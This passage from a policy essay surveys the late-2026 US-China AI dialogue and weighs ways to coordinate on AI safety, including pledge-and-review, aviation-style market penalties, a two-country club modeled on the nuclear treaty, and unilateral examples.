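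*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from the state television account 玉渊谭天, says Chinese negotiators left the details for November because time was short in September. It says the governments would first have to define what counts as a major risk and which behavior amounts to a serious loss of control. They would then have to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a country fails to report one. This is the most specific public agenda for the dialogue and the only one to mention consequences, but it is not a Chinese government proposal.

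Bessent described a gentler agenda on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to use the alert channel to prevent misunderstandings. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri wanted them to discuss what developers must do before a release. A list of such duties would start to form a common standard, unlike an exchange of practices, which leaves each country's rules unchanged.

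Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that when the two leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent later described an understanding on military AI, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it.

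The next session was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. No public account of it seems to exist. Trump and Xi were to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips through rented servers abroad, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Chips are the obvious candidate for a penalty default, since every frontier developer needs them and few companies can make them. But the Montreal penalty worked because a country could escape it by joining or by following the rules. China loses access to the best American chips however carefully its laboratories behave, so the threat of losing them can't persuade it to join a safety agreement. In a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, Bessent defended the American lead as protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in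 cyberattacks. His position makes an early exchange of chips for safety unlikely.

### Who should issue the intent

Under **pledge and review**, each state would publish the risks it will prevent, the tests it will require and the incidents it will report, and other states would question it at fixed intervals. Governments could start soon, without first agreeing on what superintelligence is, and smaller states could take part. Reviews could also show which tests catch problems early. The record of the Paris Agreement suggests the main objection, which is that countries may pledge what they already intended to do, and the least careful pledge could decide the outcome.

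AI supervision could borrow a penalty from aviation. Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration has judged whether other countries' regulators meet international safety standards. If a country fails, its airlines cannot add flights to the United States. A state that hosts large data centers or AI customers could likewise limit access to them for developers from countries without adequate supervision. Gong's comparison with aviation suggests that some Chinese experts might accept standards and reporting, though not necessarily with the United States as the judge. No other country could easily apply such a penalty to the United States.

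**A small club.** Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, and two governments can agree faster than 193. They could settle the definitions, test the incident channel and then invite others. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with the article on inspections left blank because they had not yet agreed on it. They were as hostile to each other as any two governments are today, but both wanted to limit the number of nuclear powers.

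States left out have reason to worry about that precedent. The nuclear treaty let some countries keep their weapons and barred the rest from having any. India called it discriminatory, refused to join and tested a nuclear device in 1974. An AI club might use safety as a pretext for protecting its members' lead. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of seven major initiatives on AI governance. They would bear the harm if the club failed, without having helped to write its rules. The Montreal Protocol addressed the same complaint by giving developing countries a later deadline and money. An AI club would probably have to offer something equivalent, such as computing power or a vote on revisions.

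The more immediate obstacle is that the two members, the United States and China, may not want a club. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chinese commentators want more countries to have a voice, and Beijing has criticized exclusive groups.

A single state or company can act without waiting for anyone. In 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol, the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans and showed that manufacturers could cope. In 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons before any treaty required it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published AI safety frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's first one. An example also gives others something definite to copy, which a declaration drafted by dozens of governments rarely does.

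But rivals can ignore an example without penalty. CFC use in other products kept growing after the spray-can ban, the Soviet Union expanded its secret weapons program after Nixon's decision, and when competitors did not match Anthropic's promise to pause, Anthropic gave it up. Governments and the public also have little reason to let one company, or one country's president, write a purpose for everyone. Even a sincere leader would choose wording it could accept. If others joined, they would need a right to revise that wording, and the leader might be reluctant to give up its own version.
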